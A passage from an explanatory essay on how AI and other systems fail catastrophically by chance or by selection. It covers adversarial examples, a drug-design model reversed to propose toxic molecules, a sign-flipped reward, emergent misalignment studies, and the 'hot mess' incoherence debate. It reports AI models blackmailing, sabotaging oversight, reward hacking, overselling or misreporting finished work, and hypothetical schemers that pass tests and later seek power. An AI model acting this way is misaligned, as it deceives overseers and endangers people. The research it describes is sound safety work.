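If μ, the chance that random noise crosses the boundary, is 10^-9, then Φ⁻¹(μ) is about −6 and the boundary is about 6σ away. Random noise is about 65 times that length, but it crosses the boundary only once in a billion tries because nearly all of its length is in directions that don't lead there. An attacker can move straight towards the boundary and reach it with a change of only about 6σ.

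Real error sets have more complicated shapes, but the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to all of them. If μ is below 1/2, at least half of all noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of the error set. A flat boundary keeps the errors as far away as possible for a given μ.

Making errors rarer therefore adds little distance. The bound is 2.3σ at an error rate of 1%, 6σ at one in a billion, and only about 13σ at 10^-40, the probability calculated for the imaginary engineering assistant.

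The gap between random and chosen damage comes from the large number of dimensions. In an example from Ford and colleagues, the boundary is flat, the error rate is 1% and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. In three dimensions, typical noise has a length of 0.17, less than that distance. For small colour images with 3,072 numbers, its length is 5.54, more than 20 times the distance.

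The researchers then searched for the nearest errors of real classifiers. For most images, the nearest error was about as far away as the flat-boundary formula predicts. In one case, noise with a length of about 31 made a classifier mistake a panda for a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. The formula predicted such an error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189.

### Where the bound stops

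The theorem applies to images that already contain noise and doesn't guarantee anything about the clean original. The error set could, for example, be everything outside a large sphere centred on the original. Typical noisy copies would then lie just inside the sphere, a few σ from an error, while the original would be more than 388σ from one. The experiments suggest that real classifiers are seldom like this. Ford and colleagues found an exception in a network trained to resist small changes to pictures of handwritten digits, which became harder to attack without getting better at handling noise.

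The calculation also assumes that the noise is Gaussian and that it doesn't change the correct answer. Fog and poor contrast are not Gaussian, and protecting a network against one kind of disturbance can weaken it against another. Training one classifier to resist attacks reduced its accuracy on images with severely altered contrast from 85% to 55%. The theorem gives no distance if the error set is empty, and it doesn't provide a way to find a nearby error, though searches usually succeed when the attacker can examine the network.

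The bound doesn't carry over directly to language models. Text consists of separate words and characters, so there is no equivalent of changing every pixel by a tiny amount, and no natural choice of σ. A small edit can also change the correct answer, as adding "not" to a request does. The theorem would hold if one added Gaussian noise to the numbers a model uses to represent text internally, but someone who can only type messages can't produce most of the resulting values.

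AI agents are even further from the theorem's assumptions. They take long series of actions in surroundings that respond to them, and nobody has a standard way to measure the distance between a harmless series and a catastrophic one. Most errors in these experiments were also simple, such as a wrong label on a photograph. Researchers have to search for inputs that cause serious harm to find out how close those inputs are to the ones a language model or agent ordinarily receives.

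## What happens when a search is directed at harm, deliberately or by mistake

Damage to programs and neural networks usually makes them useless, whereas a working poison or a convincing lie needs many parts that fit together. If such combinations almost never arise by chance, some process has to select them, and the danger depends on how that process comes to favour harm. Biologists can measure unusually well how rarely chance produces something that works, because they can make trillions of random molecules and test them all at once.

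### How rarely chance makes something that works

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which living things mostly use 20 kinds. Many proteins work by folding into a particular shape and binding to other molecules. Keefe and Szostak (2001), in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, made about 6 × 10^12 proteins, each with a stretch of 80 random amino acids, and looked for any that bind ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells. They attached each protein to the piece of RNA that encodes it, kept the proteins that stuck to ATP, copied those and repeated the test. Brem (2001), in *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins*, reports that after eight rounds, 6.2% of the collection stuck. The experiment yielded four new ATP-binding proteins that appeared unrelated to each other or to any known natural protein.

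Keefe and Szostak estimated that about one in 10^11 random proteins 80 amino acids long has any given function. There are 20^80, or about 10^104, possible sequences of that length, so roughly 10^93 of them would bind ATP. Eight rounds of selection raised the share of ATP-binding proteins about six-billion-fold, an average of about 17-fold per round.

The estimate may be too high. Brem points out that the early survivors seem to have used their attached RNA to hold on to the ATP, so proteins alone might succeed less often. But the estimate is in line with figures for RNA. *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* puts the share of random RNA sequences that can speed up a particular reaction at about one in 10^12 or 10^13.

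Most accidents happen to things that already work, and surveys of mutations are a better guide to these accidents. In *Site-saturation mutagenesis of 500 human protein domains*, Beltran, Jiang and colleagues (2025) set out to replace every amino acid in hundreds of domains with each of the 19 others. Domains are the parts of a protein that fold on their own. The researchers linked each domain to part of an enzyme that cells need to grow, so cells with an unstable domain grew slowly. They got results for 563,534 changes in 522 domains. Of the 621 changes listed in clinical records as causes of disease, 48% made the domain much less stable, compared with 16% of the 322 listed as harmless.

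A protein can also fail while its fold stays intact. *Allostery is a widespread cause of loss-of-function variant pathogenicity* describes two ways a mutation can cause this. The mutation can damage the site where the protein binds to other molecules, or disturb that site from a distance.

New abilities are harder to produce. *Estimating the Fitness Effects of New Mutations in the Wild Yeast* (Koufopanou, Lomas and colleagues, 2015) found abundant evidence of harmful mutations but none of beneficial ones, perhaps because the yeast lives in fairly undemanding conditions. According to *Engineering Strategies to Overcome the Stability–Function Trade-Off in Proteins*, evolution has already tuned natural proteins for both stability and function, so a random change usually makes them worse.

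A mutation that gives a protein a new function tends to weaken its fold as much as the average mutation does. According to *How Protein Stability and New Functions Trade Off*, 43% of mutations weaken a protein's fold by more than one kilocalorie per mole of folding energy, while only 7% strengthen it by as much. Successful variants often carry other mutations that restore some of the lost stability.

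A new function may therefore need two changes, one to create it and another to offset the harm the first one does. A domain of 100 amino acids has 1,900 possible single changes and about 1.8 million possible pairs. If only one pair works, someone who tests pairs blindly may need 1.8 million tries. If the first change is useful enough for selection to keep it, they can find both in fewer than 4,000.

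These surveys mostly measure breakdown. Mutations that cause disease usually do so by damaging something the body needs, and most inherited diseases can arise without selection. A snake's venom harms other animals only because its proteins work, so it needs selection to evolve.

### A drug search that rewarded toxicity

A program that designs medicines has learned a lot about which molecules affect the body, so someone can make it search for poisons by changing only what it looks for. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that looks for treatments for rare diseases, tried this after organisers invited the company to speak at a conference on chemical and biological weapons. Their program normally penalised molecules that it predicted would be toxic, and they changed it to reward those molecules instead.

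Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that a 2015 Mac produced about 40,000 candidate molecules in under six hours. They included known chemical weapons and many new molecules, some of which the program predicted would be more toxic than a notorious nerve agent. Urbina said the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before". The researchers did not narrow down the list or make any of the molecules.

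The candidates' toxicity is only predicted, and a search for the highest predictions will also pick out molecules for which the prediction is badly wrong. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, objected that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to achieve what seemed possible in theory. Someone who wanted to use one of these molecules would still have to make it, store it and deliver it. If each step had a one-in-ten chance of success, only one attempt in a thousand would lead to a usable weapon, even if every toxicity prediction were correct.

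Another critical reply, von Csefalvay's *A different shade of grey* (2022), called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and said that the world already has enough of them. This is a good objection to the claim that the program greatly increased the danger. If attackers can already choose from a list of known poisons, a longer list helps little with the steps that usually stop them. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University nevertheless thought that generating so many candidates so quickly could speed up weapons development.

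*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug design for cancer, concludes that the experiment demonstrated how easily people can redirect such a program, and that this hazard doesn't depend on whether the particular molecules are toxic. The company had used toxicity data to keep dangerous side effects out of its medicines. The researchers needed to reverse only one preference to search for those effects with the same data.

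### A reversed sign that nobody intended

Researchers at OpenAI made a similar reversal by mistake. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, were training a language model to write text that people liked. In one kind of task, the model continued a passage from a book. Workers looked at four continuations and chose the best, and the researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a second program that gives a continuation y of a passage x a score r(x, y). They then adjusted the language model to maximise

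R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the adjusted model writes y, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model would have written it. The second term, with strength β, penalises text that the original model would have been unlikely to write. This keeps the text natural, because a model adjusted only to score highly tends to drift into incoherent text.

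While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced an error that reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same error also reversed the sign of the penalty for unnatural writing, and the two reversals together kept the text close to natural language. In effect, the model was maximising −r(x, y) with the usual penalty still in place.

The workers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the starting passage. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed only when training had finished. They described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". Nobody had intended this result, which was bad by the standard of the workers' ratings but nowhere near a catastrophe.

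Chance would not have produced this text. In these tasks the model wrote 24 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,257, so there were about 10^113 possible continuations, nearly all of them meaningless. The training process found the rare sequences that were both fluent and offensive, and the coding error only set the direction of the search.

Random bit flips can destroy what a finished network has learned, but a training error that reverses the objective leaves the network's ability to learn intact. The model's bad behaviour was effective because of the penalty for unnatural writing, which also made the model useful.

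Few coding errors would have this result, since most would stop the training or leave the model unable to write. But a program has a limited number of signs, and each can only be plus or minus, so the share of errors that redirect a search could plausibly be one in a thousand or one in a million. The share of random texts that are fluent and offensive is smaller by dozens of orders of magnitude.

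### Narrow training with broad effects

The drug program and the reward model both had a score that separated harmful results from harmless ones. Researchers later found that a language model can become harmful in many ways after training on one narrow fault, even if the training data don't mention the other harms. In 2025 Betley and co-authors fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. These were 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in some replies to questions unrelated to programming, the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

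In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested whether the wrong answers caused broad misalignment or whether any narrow training would. In each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. They trained separate copies of the model on each set of answers. Copies trained on wrong answers in any subject became broadly misaligned, while copies trained on correct answers to the same questions did not.

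The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, one copy of the model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than training on obviously wrong ones. This matters for accidents because people are less likely to notice subtle errors in a large set of training data.

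The size of the effect varies greatly between models. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 sets of data. They then tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions on the same subject as the training. For each kind, they calculated

Δ = (r_after − r_before)/(1 − r_before),

where r is the share of coherent answers that show the behaviour. If the share rises from 20% to 40%, Δ is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every answer now shows the behaviour. The table gives averages over the 13 sets of data.

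| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.176 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.080 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.036 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.035 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.053 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

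For 12 of the 13 sets, the researchers trained control models on the same questions with good answers. These controls hardly changed, so the increases are mostly due to the content of the bad answers. But Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so part of its score may reflect lost competence. The training method could alter only part of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual design, which may be why that model was not affected in the same way. The researchers trained each combination of model and data only once, so a second run might give somewhat different figures.

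The behaviour closest to catastrophic harm, shown in the last column, increased least. Deception increased most in several models, though it was already common before fine-tuning, occurring in 46% to 70% of answers.

Most earlier studies had reported a single rate, the share of misaligned answers to a short list of open questions. Across these models, the insecure-code data produced an average rate of 0.00 on the eight original questions, compared with 0.18 for incorrect financial advice. The insecure code still raised the measure of discrimination by 0.18, a change that didn't show up in answers to the original questions. A low rate on a short list therefore doesn't rule out a real change, and a striking result in GPT-4o may not recur in other models.

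Other work also suggests the effect is fragile. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), only one of six fine-tuned models became significantly misaligned, giving bad answers to 18% of the test questions. The researchers had mixed ordinary conversations into the training and concluded that these suppressed the effect. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 good examples were enough to restore a model trained on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives reason for caution about such quick recoveries. Its experiments also showed an almost immediate recovery at first, but this was largely due to a difference in answer length in the training data.

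Developers rarely set out to train a model on thousands of wrong answers, so these experiments don't show how often emergent misalignment would arise by accident. Reward hacking is a more realistic route, because ordinary training can reward it without anyone noticing. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that misalignment rose when models learned to cheat in this way, but not in runs where they never learned to. On real coding tasks, Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking led to more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but not to broad misalignment.

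### Why bad behaviours arrive together

In the experiments, training a model to give wrong advice about cars also made it recommend robbing banks, which would not happen if harmful behaviours were independent. This is a real example of the shared causes that undermine the Alignment Research Center's calculation for its imaginary engineering assistant.

Wang and colleagues think the common cause is a kind of character that the model learned from human writing. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. From 2.1 million features, they picked the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. They called the most effective one a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better.

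They also trained a model using only a score that was higher for wrong answers. A score conveys much less information than a complete written answer, yet the model still became broadly misaligned. One would expect this if the model already represented bad conduct as a general concept and training only had to select it. A network trained on thousands of stories about villains may need fewer bits to represent "a villain" than "an honest adviser who lies only about cars".

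In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such features in four other models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how closely each of 822 test prompts resembled the fine-tuning data. The more distant a prompt was from that data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of models and data, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect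 inverse relationship. When they simply instructed a model to play an evil character, harmfulness did not fall with distance in this way.

The format of the training data also mattered. Rewriting medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, reduced misalignment by about half on average. Li and colleagues also identified an internal pattern associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, and found that removing this pattern from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model worse. This is strong evidence against a single internal pattern causing misalignment in all such models.

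It is weaker evidence against the idea of a learned character, because a model might adopt one mainly in situations that resemble its training. That would explain why the harm fades with distance and why single features can still raise or lower it so much. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found further signs that both the original model and the training data matter. The model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped predict which questions would later draw misaligned answers. The researchers also tried several training schedules, but had little success in finding a model that learned the narrow fault equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

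Whether the behaviour seems acceptable may also matter. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models that learned to reward hack under training prompts that presented it as acceptable scored almost as well on alignment as models that never hacked. The prompts gave them less reason to associate hacking with bad character.

### Whether good behaviour also carries over

If training on one bad habit can bring others with it, good conduct learned in training might spread in the same way. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude models. In the main tests, a fictional scenario gave the model a goal and a chance to pursue it by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took that chance in 22% of trials.

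The researchers first trained the AI on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which it behaved well. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then used answers in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%. A larger set of such answers, about 85 million tokens, lowered it to about 1%.

Training on 3 million tokens of ordinary conversations about ethics achieved the same improvement as the 85 million tokens of scenarios, and the model also did better on a separate audit of its behaviour. In these conversations, a user asked for advice about a difficult dilemma and the AI gave a thoughtful answer, without facing a dilemma or taking any action itself. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

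In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution together with fiction about admirable AIs also reduced the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues believe that Claude's earlier safety training covered too few situations in which it acted on its own, so in those situations it relied on what it had learned from stories about AI. In one test, it behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits the evidence that models learn bad characters from fiction, though the researchers don't know exactly which features of the good stories helped.

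Good behaviour in tests doesn't always carry over to other situations. Training on scenarios close to the test lowered the measured rate of misconduct without improving the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, hardly ever resorted to blackmail in the tests. Claude Opus 4.5 did so about as rarely, but Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

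OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports more discouraging results from training a model, before its final stages of training, on documents about AIs that behave either badly or well. The documents about bad behaviour made the model behave worse in settings similar to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. In more realistic conversations and tasks, it made little difference which kind of document the model had been trained on. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents survived later training. The two groups used different models, documents and tests, so either result might be specific to its setting.

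Training can therefore change far more behaviour than its examples cover, or far less, and nobody can yet reliably predict which. This makes it hard to rule out a harmful side effect by inspecting the training data, and equally hard to be confident that a correction has removed one.

### When the accident is in the selection

Urbina's team reversed a score on purpose and OpenAI's researchers reversed one by mistake, but both searches then kept harmful results and discarded harmless ones. The researchers' intentions explain how each search began, but not how likely it was to find something harmful once it was under way.

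An invented example shows how this changes the estimate of accidental risk. Suppose developers carry out 1,000 important training runs a year, and in one run out of 10,000 an unnoticed error directs training towards serious harm. That gives an expected 0.1 such errors a year. If each caused a catastrophe, they would be as dangerous as ten attackers who each have a 1% chance of success per year. The harmful fraction of a correctly trained system could be 10^-12 or 10^-40 without changing this result, because the error replaces that system with one that has a different harmful fraction.

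A mistaken search can select only for differences that its objective measures. The reversed drug score led to poisons because the company had a way to predict toxicity, and the reversed reward led to explicit text because the workers had given such text low ratings. Reversing an objective that measures only sales would probably just lose customers. This limit offers less protection against emergent misalignment, because a model that has learned about harmful conduct from human writing can start to produce it even when the training objective concerns only code or cars.

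Severe and obvious faults are also easier to catch before anyone uses the system. OpenAI's researchers found theirs as soon as they looked at the finished model. An error that makes a model slightly more deceptive could go unnoticed for much longer, particularly if the model still does its work well. None of these experiments produced anything close to a catastrophe. They show that selection can make harmful outputs common, but those outputs would still have to affect the world to cause one, just as someone would still have to make a predicted poison for it to do harm.

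The reversed sign was an accident, since the small language model had no plan and its makers wanted the opposite of what they got. If a similar typing mistake led a much more capable AI to plan harm, the mistake would still be an accident, but the harm that followed would be targeted. The AI could search for weak points as an attacker would.

Tests on random samples of behaviour offer little protection against such a system, so developers also need to check the selection process. Ziegler and colleagues suggested a mechanism like the cord that lets any worker in a Toyota factory stop the production line. With it, the people rating the text could have stopped the training while the researchers slept. The same mechanism would work if a saboteur had reversed the sign on purpose.

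## Whether AI models' errors are scattered or consistent

An AI system whose training went as planned still makes mistakes, which may differ from one attempt to the next or be the same every time. Scattered mistakes lead to a very rare catastrophic action only by chance, but a consistent error could lead to it every time, just as the reversed reward led a language model to write explicit text whatever the prompt. Every copy of the system would also share that error.

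In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess theory", that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, and supported it with a small survey. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey. Volunteers listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and organisations. Five scientists ranked them by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning roughly how well each one's behaviour fits a single consistent set of goals. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Eleven people's impressions are weak evidence, and a smart entity may look incoherent only because its goals are complicated.

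### Bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein is also an author of the 2026 paper, for which the team measured AI models' behaviour directly. They gave each model the same tasks many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is how widely individual results scatter around that average. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and approaches 1 as the mistakes become more scattered.

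Suppose two models each write the same program many times, and we run the same ten tests on every version. Model A always fails the seventh test and passes the rest. Model B fails one test at random each time. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so a test that a model fails with probability q contributes q to the error, q² to bias² and q(1 − q) to the variance. The table gives the averages over the ten tests.

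| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bias² | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.09 |
| Incoherence | 0% | 90% |

On pass-or-fail tests, incoherence is the probability that a model that failed a test would pass it on a second attempt. Model A would fail again, while Model B would pass nine times out of ten.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the openly available Qwen3, all of which can write out their reasoning before answering. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers usually collected at least 30 attempts at each task.

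On every kind of task, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty might explain this, since harder questions take longer, but the pattern also held among different attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median had much more scattered errors than the shorter ones, though they were about as accurate.

Setting a larger reasoning budget had a small effect in the opposite direction for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think this is probably because the models had more opportunity to correct themselves. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. An agent acting in the world often can't average several attempts, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone.

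The results on model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors. As size increased, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and more scattered on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on general knowledge, but the errors of Meta's Llama 3 models did not become more scattered on the hardest questions. The length of a model's reasoning predicted how scattered its errors were better than its size did.

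The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that searches for the lowest point of a function. The function had four variables and was shaped like a bowl, much steeper in some directions than in others. A conventional optimiser descended the bowl 20,000 times in short steps of equal length, and networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters learned to predict its next step from its current position. Each network then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, using only its own predictions. Bias measured how far the average end point was from the bottom of the bowl, and variance measured how widely the end points scattered.

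Larger networks finished closer to the bottom, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so their remaining error was more incoherent. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. The networks always took the same step from the same position, so the scatter came from different starting points, not randomness in their answers.

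### Industrial accidents or wrong goals

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the coherent pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. If they are right, instrumental convergence should worry us somewhat less, because an AI that keeps abandoning its plans will find it hard to take over.

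This inference doesn't cover goals that developers train for by mistake, such as the reversed reward, which was a consistent error. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers intended. Greater capability should reduce the first part and the variance, but it won't correct a badly chosen objective. If the variance is 0.09 and a bad objective contributes a bias² of 0.01, incoherence is 90%. If greater capability then cuts the variance to 0.001 and the bias stays the same, incoherence falls to about 9%. Hägele and colleagues therefore want relatively more research on reward hacking and badly specified goals.

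The "Hot Mess" paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning its state changes step by step according to a rule. Systems that optimise a fixed objective have measure zero among all dynamical systems, so a random draw would almost never produce one. This counting argument has the same weakness as the one for scheming. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) quotes Claude Opus 4.5's point that systems able to write grammatical English also have measure zero. Training produces them anyway. The "Hot Mess" researchers replied that this was their point, since developers have to work hard for every useful property. But that is no reason to expect reliable goal pursuit to be harder to train than any other useful property.

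### What the ratio leaves out

RobertM mainly objects that incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, doesn't measure how much error there is. A model with a variance of 10^-3 and a bias of 10^-6 would be almost completely incoherent, and he sees no reason to find that reassuring. The researchers replied that this would be a much better situation, because the model's unwanted goals would not be consistent across copies or over time. They are right that less bias is better, but the ratio alone doesn't show how much bias there is. If variance falls from 0.09 to 0.0099 and bias² falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, both kinds of error decrease, but incoherence rises from 90% to 99%.

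The formula creates a more serious problem for catastrophic harm. On a single pass-or-fail test, incoherence equals 1 − q, where q is the probability of failure, so any rare failure scores as highly incoherent. An AI that sabotages its users in one run out of 1,000, always by the same plan, scores 99.9%, the same as an AI that makes a random slip equally often.

Allowing more possible answers helps distinguish consistent errors from scattered ones only if errors are common. Suppose a model answers a question with four options and gets it wrong 60% of the time. Under one of the paper's formulas, its incoherence is 40% if it always picks the same wrong answer and 60% if it spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong answers. If it is wrong only 3% of the time, the figures are 97% and 98%. The measure can therefore barely distinguish a rare plan from a rare accident. If a particular input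 triggered the plan every time, the plan would show up as bias, but only in a test that included that input.

RobertM also complained that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers. The authors replied that a schemer would count as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true once the schemer acts, but during testing, as RobertM pointed out, it would look friendly, and its only visible errors would be ordinary mistakes.

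David Johnston, who defended the paper in the comments, thought the results were still relevant. If an AI's abilities carried over to new situations better than its good intentions did, its failures should be competent and consistent, like those of the game-playing AI that ran to the right and ignored the coin. Scattered failures are therefore evidence that abilities don't carry over better than intentions. He called this evidence "extremely weak", which seems fair because the tests used 2025 models and questions with known answers.

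Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, objects to this need for known answers. She worries about models whose outputs stay consistent and pass every check but gradually stop matching reality. Such drift would count as bias if testers knew the correct answers, but in open-ended work they often don't. Kinne founded a company that has a method for detecting such drift. Her main example, recalls of medical devices that use AI, illustrates the consequences of inadequate testing more than it does drift.

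### What "incoherent" means

Several critics objected that the paper gave an ordinary word a technical meaning and then drew conclusions about the ordinary meaning. The authors largely accepted this. One suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had studied, and agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. Another apologised for the hastily written blog post that accompanied the paper. The team revised the paper and the post, and the paper now uses the term "error-incoherence".

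The more precise name shows that the measure compares separate attempts. An agent might adopt a different harmful plan every time it starts and carry out each one competently. It would score as highly incoherent, yet every run would be dangerous. Johnston doubts that such an agent would be stable, since one that chooses a new goal today is liable to choose another tomorrow. But it might keep to a plan it had written in its notes. Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to act unpredictably. An attacker who varied their methods for that reason would also look incoherent.

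*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) measures inconsistency within a single explanation. Agents in one test could either wait or eat. Among those that failed, the share that argued for both rose from 0.43% in the quarter with the least dense reasoning to 1.89% in the quarter with the densest. The correlation was only 0.04, so the density of an agent's reasoning barely helps predict whether it will contradict itself.

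Incoherence also covers failures with different causes. Suppose an agent deletes a database that a hospital is using. It may have lost track of an instruction it read hours earlier, never checked whether anyone needed the database, or known the risk and judged it badly. All three would count as variance if they happened in some attempts and not in others. But repeating the instruction just before the deletion would help only in the first case, and requiring a check would help mainly in the second.

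### Other explanations for the results

The fact that models make more mistakes on harder tasks isn't enough to explain the main result, although one commenter thought it made the result trivial. If a model's failure rate rose from 10% to 40% on every pass-or-fail test, its incoherence would fall from 90% to 60%.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a better alternative explanation. For many questions, a short chain of reasoning can plausibly support only one or two of the answers, while a long chain can support more. Longer attempts would then give more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model was answering. This weakens any claim that long reasoning makes models incoherent. But the correlation between longer reasoning and more varied answers, whatever its cause, still helps predict what failures on long tasks will look like.

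RobertM accused the paper of selectively emphasising its results on model size. Larger Gemma 3 models were less incoherent on four of the five groups of questions and slightly more incoherent on the hardest group. The authors replied that greater intelligence was robustly linked to greater incoherence in two of their three settings. But those two were the survey and the experiment with the bowl-shaped function, and results were mixed in the one setting that used real language models. RobertM also objected that the smallest networks in the bowl experiment missed the bottom because they lacked the ability to reach it, which is different from having another goal. The evidence therefore does little to show whether larger models will fail more or less consistently.

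### Consistent misbehaviour without a single goal

An AI's misbehaviour can have a consistent direction even if the AI is not pursuing one coherent goal. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't. On very difficult tasks, they quite often cheat without making that clear. The essay draws mainly on its author's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on long tasks that are hard to check, so it doesn't measure how common such behaviour is in ordinary use.

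The author calls this tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and thinks much of it comes from a jumble of motivations that did well in training. When he asked the models directly, they usually admitted that they had not followed all their instructions, which a determined deceiver probably wouldn't do. He doesn't regard the behaviour as intentional sabotage. But the errors all tend to make the work look better than it is, so averaging or repeating the work wouldn't remove them.

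Redwood Research nevertheless considers the problem potentially catastrophic. Models could learn to seek apparent success over longer periods and tamper with the evidence people use to judge them, which could lead to a takeover as the models became more capable. Training that rewards cheating could also produce schemers, models that cheat in training but behave well in ordinary use until they have a chance to gain power. Both routes are speculative. The author gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour he had seen would be greatly reduced within a year, though he expected it to persist on tasks that are very hard to check.

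This account fits neither of the two pictures in the hot mess debate. A company whose employees exaggerate their results can consistently make bad decisions even if nobody there wants to. This would be catastrophic only if the exaggeration affected something important enough, such as a report on whether the next AI system is safe.

### When copies fail together

Copies of a model share its consistent errors, but errors that come from randomness in its answers can differ from copy to copy. Suppose 1,000 copies each have a 0.001 probability of failing today. The table compares fully independent errors with fully shared ones.

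| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one copy fails | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance that at least ten fail | about 1 in 10 million | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | 10^-3000 | 0.1% |

Whether independent or shared errors are more dangerous depends on how many failures it takes to cause a catastrophe. If one failure is enough, independent errors are about 630 times as likely as shared errors to cause a catastrophe. If society can absorb nine failures in a day but not ten, shared errors are the more likely cause, by a factor of roughly 10,000.

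Copies of a model can fail at the same time without cooperating. A thousand copies that all stop working at once cause an outage, while a thousand that share a harmful goal might cooperate to achieve it. The calculation is the same in both cases, so it can't show which is more likely.

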